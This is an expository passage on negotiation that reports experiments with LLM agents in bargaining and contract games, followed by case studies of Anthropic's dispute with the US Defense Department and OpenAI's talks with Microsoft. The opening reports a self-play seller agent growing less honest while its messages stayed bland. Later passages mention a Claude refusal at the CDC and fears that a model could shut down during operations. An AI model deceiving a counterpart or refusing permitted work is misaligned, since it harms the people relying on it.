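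Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a single model to play both buyer and seller against itself. The two sides didn't settle on an equal division, and prices moved in the seller's favour in most conditions. More talks failed, and the combined gains fell by up to 14% of the surplus. In one condition, the seller gained 15% of the surplus while the buyer lost 22%. Where neither side knew the other's limit, the seller became less honest and the buyer became more trusting. The agents' messages stayed bland while their offers went past the other side's limit.

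These results come from one small model that did no written reasoning before it answered, so larger models may respond differently. The reward used in training also matters. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then raised the number of deals again but reduced the gains in surplus share. They attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a harmful acceptance.

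### An option that the buyer can renegotiate

Suppose a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine to one buyer's needs, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. If the buyer names the price afterwards, it can offer $1,000. The seller has already spent the $8,000 and has no other buyer, so it does best to accept and loses $7,000 overall. A seller that foresees this won't adapt the machine, and the parties miss a net gain of $4,000. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

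A contract can protect the seller by giving the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 and ruling out any other sale. The buyer will then buy an adapted machine but not an unadapted one, so the seller earns $7,000 by adapting it. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, it can offer $1,000 as before, and the seller will again do best to accept.

Yao, Yang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). The models played 1,440 games across 96 business scenarios, five contract types and three model pairings. The table shows how often the seller adapted the product. The figures for people come from a 2011 experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, who used the same numbers in euros instead of thousands of dollars.

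| Contract | After the seller's decision | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention $15,000 as a common price | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale takes place at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | The buyer pays $15,000 or there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer pays $15,000 or names another price | 67.2% | 0% |

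The agents did what theory predicts in every case. Under the fixed price, the seller had no reason to adapt the product, so every buyer refused to sign. The renegotiable option worked fairly well for people, perhaps because the contract price influenced what each side felt entitled to. The contract price had no such effect on the AI buyers. When Yao and colleagues told them in separate trials that the seller had already adapted the product, none offered more than $1,000, as the sellers expected.

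The agents might have been repeating the textbook rule that options protect investment, so Yao and colleagues ran some games in which the option price was low enough that the buyer would purchase even an unadapted product. Adapting the product was then a waste. None of the 48 sellers in these games adapted it, so they were following the payoffs rather than the rule.

The option without renegotiation raises the total gain from $10,000 to $14,000, but a buyer might not choose it. At an option price of $15,000, the buyer gains $7,000, but with no contract it could get the unadapted machine for almost nothing and gain about $10,000. An option price between $10,000 and $12,000 would leave both sides better off. The buyers in the experiment couldn't choose between contracts, and refusing the one offered meant no trade.

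All the games were one-shot, so neither side could build a reputation for treating investors fairly. Smaller models also reasoned less well. In a related test, the agent played a buyer who made the investment and set the price. Opus 5.5 and Sol chose the best investment in all 384 decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of $89,000 out of a possible $137,000, mostly by offering far more than the minimum the seller would have accepted.

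### Contracts that the agents negotiate

Wyse and colleagues let agents write their own contracts. Two players cross a small board and must give up a coloured chip to enter each square, but neither has chips of the other's colour. They can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves. The tests, published in July 2026, used GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen3 models, and newer models may play better. The agents played on 80 boards, mostly with one game for each combination of board and contract type.

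Without contracts, agents did not keep 32% of their promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate was 1% for Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smaller Qwen model. When a computer program enforced the agreed payments, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Contracts in ordinary language were less useful than contracts in code, even though another AI model interpreted and enforced them. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a contract in code and 46% with one in ordinary language. Both types of contract covered about the same number of squares and usually left some gaps, but agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

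On half the boards, one player could finish alone and so had a good outside option. Contracts written in code raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. In 49% of these contracts, each side agreed to pay for the same number of squares. The stronger player's advantage may have been hard to see in a contract about squares. When the agents negotiated over points instead, the results were often very unequal, and stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers did well.

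Binding contracts don't always work better than non-binding messages. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,535 scenarios in which two parties each choose between two actions, such as limiting or accelerating autonomous weapons. Without help, six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose the action that was best for both parties together 62% of the time. Binding contracts raised this rate by only 3 percentage points, and non-binding messages raised it by at least as much. A trusted mediator who recommended an action to each side raised it by 31 points.

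Chicken is a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In scenarios based on it, crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models often drove straight when they predicted that the other driver would swerve, and crashed when both did this. These contracts were only text added to the prompt, so the models could still choose either action, whereas the rules enforced the contracts in the board game and the hold-up experiment.

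### How much the prompt decides

Cobben and colleagues also found that models make more selfish choices when a prompt draws attention to payoffs. Across 14 models, adding numerical payoffs to Chicken and Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios reduced the share of choices that were best for both parties together by about 11 percentage points. When the prompt contained only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the models defected, which is the individually rational choice, 91% of the time on average.

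The wording of the prompts affects how far the hold-up results apply. In a further experiment, Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit, and no investment rate changed. But the prompts still set out the game and its payoffs in numbers. An agent with vaguer instructions, such as "buy machines and keep good relations with suppliers", might behave more like the people in the earlier experiment.

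Prompts can also supply skills that a model lacks. Zhu and colleagues added private steps in which an agent tracked the other side's priorities and planned its next offer. In a job negotiation between two copies of Grok-3, this raised the combined gains from 85% to 96% of the maximum, compared with 87% for pairs of students. GPT-5 already achieved 96% without the extra steps and improved by only one percentage point with them. But in talks with several terms, the steps reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculation accuracy from 80% to 57%.

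## Case: Anthropic and the US Defense Department, 2025–2026

Experimenters can give an AI agent its limit as a number and read all its messages, but companies and governments usually keep their limits and messages secret. The dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, is a partial exception. Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, and the lawsuits made public three months of emails between the negotiators, a sworn account of their main meeting, and an estimate of what the company could lose. The two sides disagreed about who may limit how the military uses Anthropic's model, Claude.

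### The contract and the two exceptions

In July 2025, the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m to develop prototypes. The software company Palantir had already built Claude into systems on classified networks. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI on the same day. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, put the maximum value of each of the four contracts at $200m.

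Anthropic's usage policy for the Department permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main public record of the dispute. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Department used Claude. While the limits were in force, the Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

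In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a Department platform called GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From 4 December to 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

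Both sides also stated their positions publicly. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Later that month, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government hasn't disputed, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

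Two days later, Amodei (2026) publicly refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Department, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department.

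Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) also described recent conversations as productive. But the two sides didn't reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic filed lawsuits in California and Washington.

### Wider dealings with the government

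The government didn't consistently treat Anthropic as a danger. In April, the company briefed officials on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and later gave government partners access. News reports cited in the California ruling described the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, as one of the first users. Amodei also met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together.

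Meanwhile, the Department found other suppliers. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems.

In June, the Commerce Department also restricted Anthropic's products. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations and a related model, Fable 5, to the public. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, then restored them when the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June.

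Harris and Cho describe these export controls alongside the contract dispute but don't attribute them to it. The controls show how much harm the government can do to an AI developer that doesn't depend on government contracts, but they aren't evidence that the government was trying to force Anthropic to change its contract terms.

The emails between Amodei and Michael became public at the end of June. Constantin's news report on them, *Anthropic* (2026), found that Amodei had consistently insisted on the same two limits.

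### Two courts disagree

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the President's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the two designations on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond.

Lin also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage and similar hidden interference by an adversary. Michael had warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. But the government didn't dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model on the Department's systems, and stopped relying on Michael's claim. The Department's rules required an intelligence official to assess the risk, but Michael, who was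 negotiating the contract, had written the assessment.

The other designation rested on a different law, and Anthropic had to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during the war with Iran.

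On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. An analysis by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the majority read this second law as covering risks that involve no malicious intent. The majority also saw the dispute as contractual. In its view, the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Department considered essential, not for speaking out.

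Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises this reasoning. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply a harmful update. The firm warns that the same logic could make a cloud provider a supply chain risk because it would cut off a government customer that didn't pay.

Together, the rulings allow the Department to remove Anthropic's products from its own systems and supply chain, but they don't allow Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Civilian agencies are free to buy Claude, and Anthropic made a deal with them in October.

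On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, in remarks that Freedom Bunker (2026) republished. Asked whether the Department still used Claude, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or for uses Anthropic refuses to allow.

### What each side could get without a deal

Neither side has published its reservation value, but the documents give a rough idea of their alternatives at three points.

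In early February, Anthropic had little revenue at stake in the contract itself. The contract was capped at $200m over two years, an average of at most $100m a year. The company announced on 12 February that its revenue was running at $14bn a year, so the contract was worth at most about 0.7% of that. This figure excludes sales to defence contractors, but the company could clearly survive without the contract.

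The Department had willing suppliers but no ready replacement for Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safeguards row*, relaying an Axios report from mid-February, described Claude as the only AI model on the military's classified systems. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to remove their safeguards, but their models weren't yet in use on those systems. An unnamed Pentagon official admitted that removing Claude would be very difficult. Like the developer in the computing-time example, the Department had to account for the cost of switching when valuing its alternative.

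By March, the designation had potentially made Anthropic much worse off without a deal. The company estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2bn would be 20 times the contract's average annual ceiling. Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. One partner had already replaced Claude with another model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

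The Department now had an agreement with OpenAI, but it was also at war. Duffy notes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours of the designation, with the help of Anthropic's tools. The six-month phase-out meant that the Department did not lose Claude immediately.

By November, each side could manage without the other more easily than before. The Department had agreements with eight other companies. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and its revenue had been running at more than $47bn a year in May, which reduced the contract's share of revenue to about 0.2%.

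| | Anthropic without a deal | The Department without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | Loses up to $100m a year, about 0.7% of revenue | Has willing suppliers, but only Claude runs on classified systems |
| March | Could lose billions if the government's measures stand | Has a deal with OpenAI and six months to replace Claude, during a war |
| November | Excluded from Department work, but has far more revenue elsewhere | Has agreements with eight other technology companies |

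These changes probably made a deal less likely. The Department gains less from Claude once other models can do the same work, and the contract is a smaller share of Anthropic's business. If the surplus from a deal has shrunk, each side has less reason to compromise on a principle.

While the talks continued, the Department could keep using Claude under the old terms, but only within Anthropic's limits, so those terms were an inside option for both sides. Delay preserved the limits Anthropic wanted. This gave the Department a reason to set a deadline, although no public document confirms that this was why Hegseth set one.

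### Was Anthropic's refusal a commitment?

Anthropic's public refusal looks like Schelling's tactic of making a concession embarrassing. But if Anthropic preferred losing the contract to dropping the two limits, it needed no commitment and was simply stating its reservation value.

Most of the evidence supports this simpler explanation. Amodei insisted on the same limits in private emails as in public, and the contract was a small part of the company's revenue. He also repeatedly offered to help the Department replace Claude, which would have been a strange way to win a better deal, since the company's leverage came mainly from how hard Claude was to replace. The offers may have had other motives, such as protecting the company's reputation or making it harder to justify compulsion.

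The public statements could still have made it harder for Anthropic to change its mind. The Department clearly saw them, as Schelling's theory requires, and a retreat might have hurt the company. Anthropic had said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. The day after the designation, Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States, while some ChatGPT users reportedly deleted ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's deal. A later retreat might have lost Anthropic some of these new customers.

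But a commitment works best when the other side is still free to give way, and the Department had committed itself to the opposite demand. It was in the position of Schelling's union with many plants, because Hegseth's January order covered all suppliers. If he made an exception for Anthropic, others could ask for one too.

It is unclear which side committed first, because Hegseth's order came before Amodei's public refusal, but Anthropic's limits had been in the Department's usage policy all along. The public record fits Crawford's account of impasse, in which neither side backs down, but it doesn't show how damaging either side thought backing down would be.

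Publicity made the private talks harder. Amodei and Michael both complained in their emails about the "noise" in the press. Schelling's remedy, secrecy, was no longer available because newspapers were reporting both sides' demands by February.

The public campaign may also have provoked retaliation, which simple models of commitment leave out. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations and becoming hostile in the press. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic was punished for this public criticism rather than for its contract terms. The appeals court disagreed, so the effect of going public remains disputed.

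### Was the designation a threat?

The Department's ordinary alternative was to end the contract and buy from somebody else. Lin wrote in her March ruling that the Department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Anthropic's lawyer argued the same before the appeals court in May, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. The designation went further because it also endangered the company's business with other customers.

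In Nash's theory of variable threats, such a step can benefit the side that takes it if it hurts the other side more. The designation seemed to meet this condition financially. Anthropic feared losing billions, while the Department would have lost Claude anyway by ending the contract. The designation's additional costs to the Department came mainly from disruption to contractors. Trade associations told the court that their members had to terminate contracts and re-engineer products.

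The threat was less convincing in other respects, because Anthropic had reason to doubt that Hegseth could carry out all of it. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that he had no legal authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company, and the government's lawyers later conceded this. The law therefore didn't allow the most damaging part of the threat, although the appeals court upheld a narrower exclusion.

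Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile. Amodei pointed out that one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Making both threats made it harder to believe that either followed from a careful assessment, although the government could have had a reason to compel a supplier it distrusted.

A party must also believe that conceding will prevent the harm. Hegseth's ultimatum met this condition, since he promised no designation if Anthropic accepted by the deadline. But Trump announced his ban 73 minutes before the deadline and said the government would never do business with the company again. In court, the government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract's terms. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have protected the company. Anthropic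 didn't know of that argument when it refused, so the argument cannot explain the refusal.

The threat didn't make Anthropic give up either limit. It might have discouraged other suppliers from asking for similar limits, which Lin thought was part of its purpose. But OpenAI, Google and xAI had reportedly accepted the Department's terms before Hegseth issued his ultimatum, so the designation can't have caused their original decisions.

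### Principle, politics or bargaining

Both sides deny that they were only trying to gain leverage. Anthropic says that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violates Americans' rights. It also says that its two exceptions never affected a government mission and that it doesn't want a role in military decisions.

The Department says it cannot let a supplier veto lawful operations. Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the company's limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Department that the company did not object to that use.

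The appeals court found the Department's concern reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear that restricted models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. The judges cited past cases in which Claude had refused requests, including one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version. According to the California ruling, Anthropic resolved that problem promptly, and the agency never suggested malice.

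If this explanation is right, the designation was a precaution rather than a bargaining tactic. But that wouldn't explain why Trump also banned Claude at agencies with no role in military operations, or why Michael was still trying to sign a contract the day after the designation.

Duffy sees Hegseth's announcement as a "power play" meant to destroy the company. Trump had called Anthropic "radical left", and Hegseth had accused it of arrogance. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei attributed the government's hostility partly to the company's failure to support Trump. He later apologised for the tone and said the memo didn't reflect his considered views.

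No single motive explains everything the government did. Hegseth's ultimatum was a conditional threat with a deadline, the kind bargaining theory predicts. Trump's permanent ban looks more like punishment, because it left Anthropic nothing to gain by conceding. Lin described two separate courses of action, in which officials punished the company publicly while Michael kept negotiating by email. Modeling the Department as one bargainer with one aim would leave out this division.

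Anthropic's conduct is easier to reconcile with principle, but a company can sincerely object to a use of its product and also hope that its customer will give way because the product is hard to replace. Amodei did both in his February statement, where he reminded the Department of Claude's value and asked it to reconsider.

### Was there a zone of agreement?

The two sides had worked together under the disputed limits for almost two years, so both had once preferred those limits to no deal. Hegseth's January order made it harder for the Department to accept those terms openly. Whether a zone of agreement still existed in February depends on how much each side would have given up to keep working together.

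Michael's "very close" email is the best evidence that a deal was possible. He wrote it after Amodei sent a new draft and after the designation showed that the Department was willing to break with the company. Lin thought the record plausibly supported the view that the government would have made a deal quietly after punishing Anthropic in public.

But two parties can agree on nearly every word of a contract and still have no zone of agreement. The press reported a late offer from the Department in which the analysis of bulk data was the deciding issue. The August ruling doesn't describe this offer, so the reports are weaker evidence than the emails. If the reports are right, surveillance was a larger obstacle at the end than autonomous weapons.

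Amodei explained in his February statement that bulk data mattered so much because the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a profile of almost anyone. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have met Anthropic's concern, because a contract that allowed all lawful uses would have permitted much of what the company meant by mass surveillance.

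If the Department insisted on this use and Anthropic would rather lose the contract than permit it, no deal could have suited both. But the Department may have objected mainly to letting a supplier set the limit. In that case, the two sides might have found wording that ruled out the analysis Anthropic feared without giving the company any say over operations. Better drafting, or less publicity, could then have prevented the impasse. Michael's email makes this plausible, but it doesn't show whether he would have accepted such a limit.

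An agreement looked further away in November. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, well beyond the two exceptions the company describes. He may have been referring to older restrictions that Anthropic had offered to drop in the unsigned contract. Even if Anthropic wins its appeal, the Department won't have to buy Claude, and it now has other suppliers that accept its terms.

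## Case: OpenAI's talks with Microsoft and two attorneys general, 2025–2026

Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's terms because it had plenty of other business. OpenAI had less freedom in 2025. It wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company, but it needed consent from Microsoft, its largest investor, and from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If it didn't finish by the end of the year, it also risked losing money that other investors had promised. OpenAI reached agreements with Microsoft and both attorneys general in late October 2025, and renegotiated the Microsoft agreement in April 2026.

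### Why OpenAI needed three consents

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019, the nonprofit created a commercial subsidiary to raise money. Investors could earn only up to a cap, and any further profit belonged to the nonprofit. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of this structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon.

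Microsoft had invested more than $13bn in return for a share of the subsidiary's profits, up to a limit. According to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war*, the restructuring meant converting this share into a specific stake in the new company, and Microsoft had to approve the conversion.

The attorneys general had power over the plan because OpenAI was a charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case were "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. Either attorney general could sue or set conditions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall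 Street Journal*. OpenAI's lawyers avoided arguing about the limits of California's authority while the two sides were cooperating, which left the company free to raise the issue in court if cooperation ended.

The investors' conditions worsened OpenAI's alternative to a deal. Criddle, Kinder and colleagues (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks* that investments from the two latest funding rounds would become debt if the conversion failed. SoftBank, which led the latest round, could also cut its $30bn investment by $10bn if OpenAI missed the deadline.

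Without the $10bn, OpenAI would presumably have given SoftBank fewer shares. Its loss would therefore have been the difference between what the money was worth to OpenAI and what the shares it didn't give up were worth, plus the trouble of finding another investor after a failed restructuring. People close to OpenAI also told Criddle and colleagues that they expected investors to stay if the deal was only late.

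The deadline had the opposite effect to the bet in Schelling's house example, which penalised the buyer for conceding. OpenAI faced a penalty if it reached no deal, so it had more reason to accept a bad one. The other parties knew about the penalty because newspapers had reported it.

### Microsoft's running contract

In June 2025, Criddle and colleagues reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract until 2030. The contract gave it exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models and 20% of OpenAI's revenue, up to $92bn. A person close to Microsoft said the company was happy with these terms. Another source said the proposed deal would give Microsoft shares but take away revenue, which its investors cared about more.

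The contract was an inside option, because Microsoft benefited from it while the talks went on. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* cites leaked documents that put Microsoft's net income from revenue sharing at $865.8m for the first nine months of 2025. Leaving the talks would have brought Microsoft nothing new, because it would have kept the same contract.

The distinction between inside and outside options affects the predicted terms. Suppose a new deal would be worth 100 to the two companies together, while the old contract is worth 40 to Microsoft and 30 to OpenAI. If these were outside options, two equally patient companies would get 50 each. Since they are inside options, each company should get what the old contract is worth to it plus half of the remaining 30, which gives Microsoft 55 and OpenAI 45.

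If missing the investors' deadline would reduce OpenAI's payoff without a deal from 30 to 10, Microsoft would get 65 and OpenAI 35. Microsoft would gain 10 even though its contract is no better than before. This fits a complaint from a person close to OpenAI, who told Criddle and colleagues that Microsoft was holding out to make OpenAI "sweat".

But Microsoft would also have suffered if OpenAI had run short of money, because it was entitled to part of OpenAI's profits and built products on OpenAI's models. If Microsoft also lost 10 from the missed deadline, the division would be 60 and 40, so Microsoft would keep only half of its advantage from the deadline.

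Evidence from a later trial suggests that Microsoft had long worried about this dependence. In an internal email from April 2022, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed fear that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" and OpenAI the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* By 2025, Microsoft had reduced the risk somewhat by building up its own AI team and offering other developers' models, such as xAI's Grok, to its cloud customers. The email is therefore weak evidence of how much Microsoft still needed OpenAI during the talks, but it is a reason to doubt that the company was as relaxed as its sources claimed.

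### The AGI clause and the antitrust complaint

OpenAI had two ways to make Microsoft's alternative worse. One was a contract clause that would sharply reduce Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board had the power to decide when that had happened. The clause also allowed OpenAI to stop paying Microsoft, as Verdict reported when the companies later removed the clause.

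A clause like this can shift the terms even if nobody uses it. Suppose a contract pays Microsoft 10 a year for five years, or 50 in total. If there is a 20% chance before each payment that OpenAI will declare AGI and end the payments, Microsoft's expected total falls to about 27, and OpenAI can expect to keep the other 23. This lowers Microsoft's disagreement payoff by 23 and raises OpenAI's by the same amount, so their shares under Nash's formula also shift by 23 in OpenAI's favor.

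An immediate declaration would have been much less credible. Windows Central's *Microsoft wants to cut OpenAI's "AGI escape hatch"* mentions a report that OpenAI might declare AGI because of an AI coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that its newest model, GPT-5, still lacked several important abilities. A declaration could also have ended the talks and the restructuring that depended on them. One source compared the threat to "mutually assured destruction", because OpenAI would struggle to raise money again if it missed the deadline. The clause was probably more valuable as a long-term risk to Microsoft than as a threat for 2025. Both companies seem to have thought it mattered, since Microsoft wanted to remove it and OpenAI wanted to keep some version of it.

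OpenAI's other option was to accuse Microsoft of violating competition law. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed this as a "nuclear option". According to heise online's *Microsoft wants to sit out the contract with OpenAI until 2030*, OpenAI would show its contracts with Microsoft to the US antitrust authorities if the talks failed.

In Nash's theory of threats, threatening a complaint would help OpenAI if the complaint would hurt Microsoft more than OpenAI. Axios warned that a complaint could backfire, since closer government oversight might extend to OpenAI. An investigation was also unlikely to finish before the investors' deadline. OpenAI never made the threat publicly, and the two companies said in a joint statement that they were optimistic about the talks. There is no evidence that the prospect of a complaint changed the terms.

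### The October 2025 deal

The companies announced a new agreement on 28 October, two months before the deadline. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft supported the restructuring and received a stake of about 27%, worth approximately $135bn. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250bn of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

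The agreement also changed the AGI clause. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

The table compares these terms with those before and after. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

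| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2030, with much less access after AGI | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's sales through other clouds | Microsoft has exclusive rights to sell access to the models | Non-API products, and API access for US national security customers | All products |
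| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | The clause is gone |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, up to $92bn | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |

Microsoft gained the most in the area where its old contract was weakest. It had risked losing most of its access if OpenAI's board declared AGI, and the new deal secured its rights for two more years. One would expect this from a party that could live with its existing contract and wanted something better in return for changing it. But this is only weak support for the theory, because any deal Microsoft signed voluntarily should have looked at least as good to it as the old contract. A stronger test would compare the deal with the one Microsoft would have accepted without a contract to fall back on,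 but nobody can observe that.

The size of the stake is also hard to interpret. The companies had discussed stakes from 20% to 49%, and Axios relayed a report that OpenAI had proposed roughly 33% if Microsoft gave up its rights to future profits. Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% without the shares OpenAI issued in its latest funding rounds. That looks close to OpenAI's proposal, but it is unclear from the report whether the 33% was calculated with those shares included.

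Even a precise figure wouldn't show how the companies divided the surplus, because they never published their limits. With the other terms fixed, a stake of 27% would split the surplus equally if Microsoft would have accepted as little as 20% and OpenAI would have given as much as 34%. If the limits were 26% and 49%, OpenAI would have kept nearly all the surplus. At the valuation the deal implies, about $500bn, each percentage point was worth about $5bn. The figures of 20% and 49% don't establish the companies' limits, because a number a company puts forward in negotiations may be a target or a bluff.

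The $250bn cloud purchase is also hard to count as a gain for one side. OpenAI would get computing power for its money, at a time when its executives said they were struggling to get enough. Microsoft's gain was its profit on the sale, and OpenAI's loss, if any, was whatever Azure charged above other suppliers' prices. The companies didn't disclose either figure.

### How Amazon changed the talks

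OpenAI had wanted to sell API access through Amazon and Google since at least 2025. API sales then made up about a quarter of its $12bn annual recurring revenue, according to Windows Central. In October 2025 it won the right to do this for US national security customers only, and six months later the right was extended to all customers.

In February 2026, OpenAI reached a $50bn agreement with Amazon. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that Microsoft believed OpenAI's plan to sell AI products through Amazon's cloud might break the Azure contract. By March, Microsoft was considering legal action, according to Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*. Altman and Nadella then negotiated new terms in person, and Microsoft (2026) announced them on 27 April.

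The Amazon agreement gave OpenAI another partner, and it may also have worked as a commitment. If OpenAI had only asked Microsoft for permission to use other clouds, it could easily have accepted a refusal. After it signed with Amazon, giving way to Microsoft would have meant disappointing a new partner with a great deal of money to offer. Microsoft could still sue, but it would have been suing a company in which it held a large stake.

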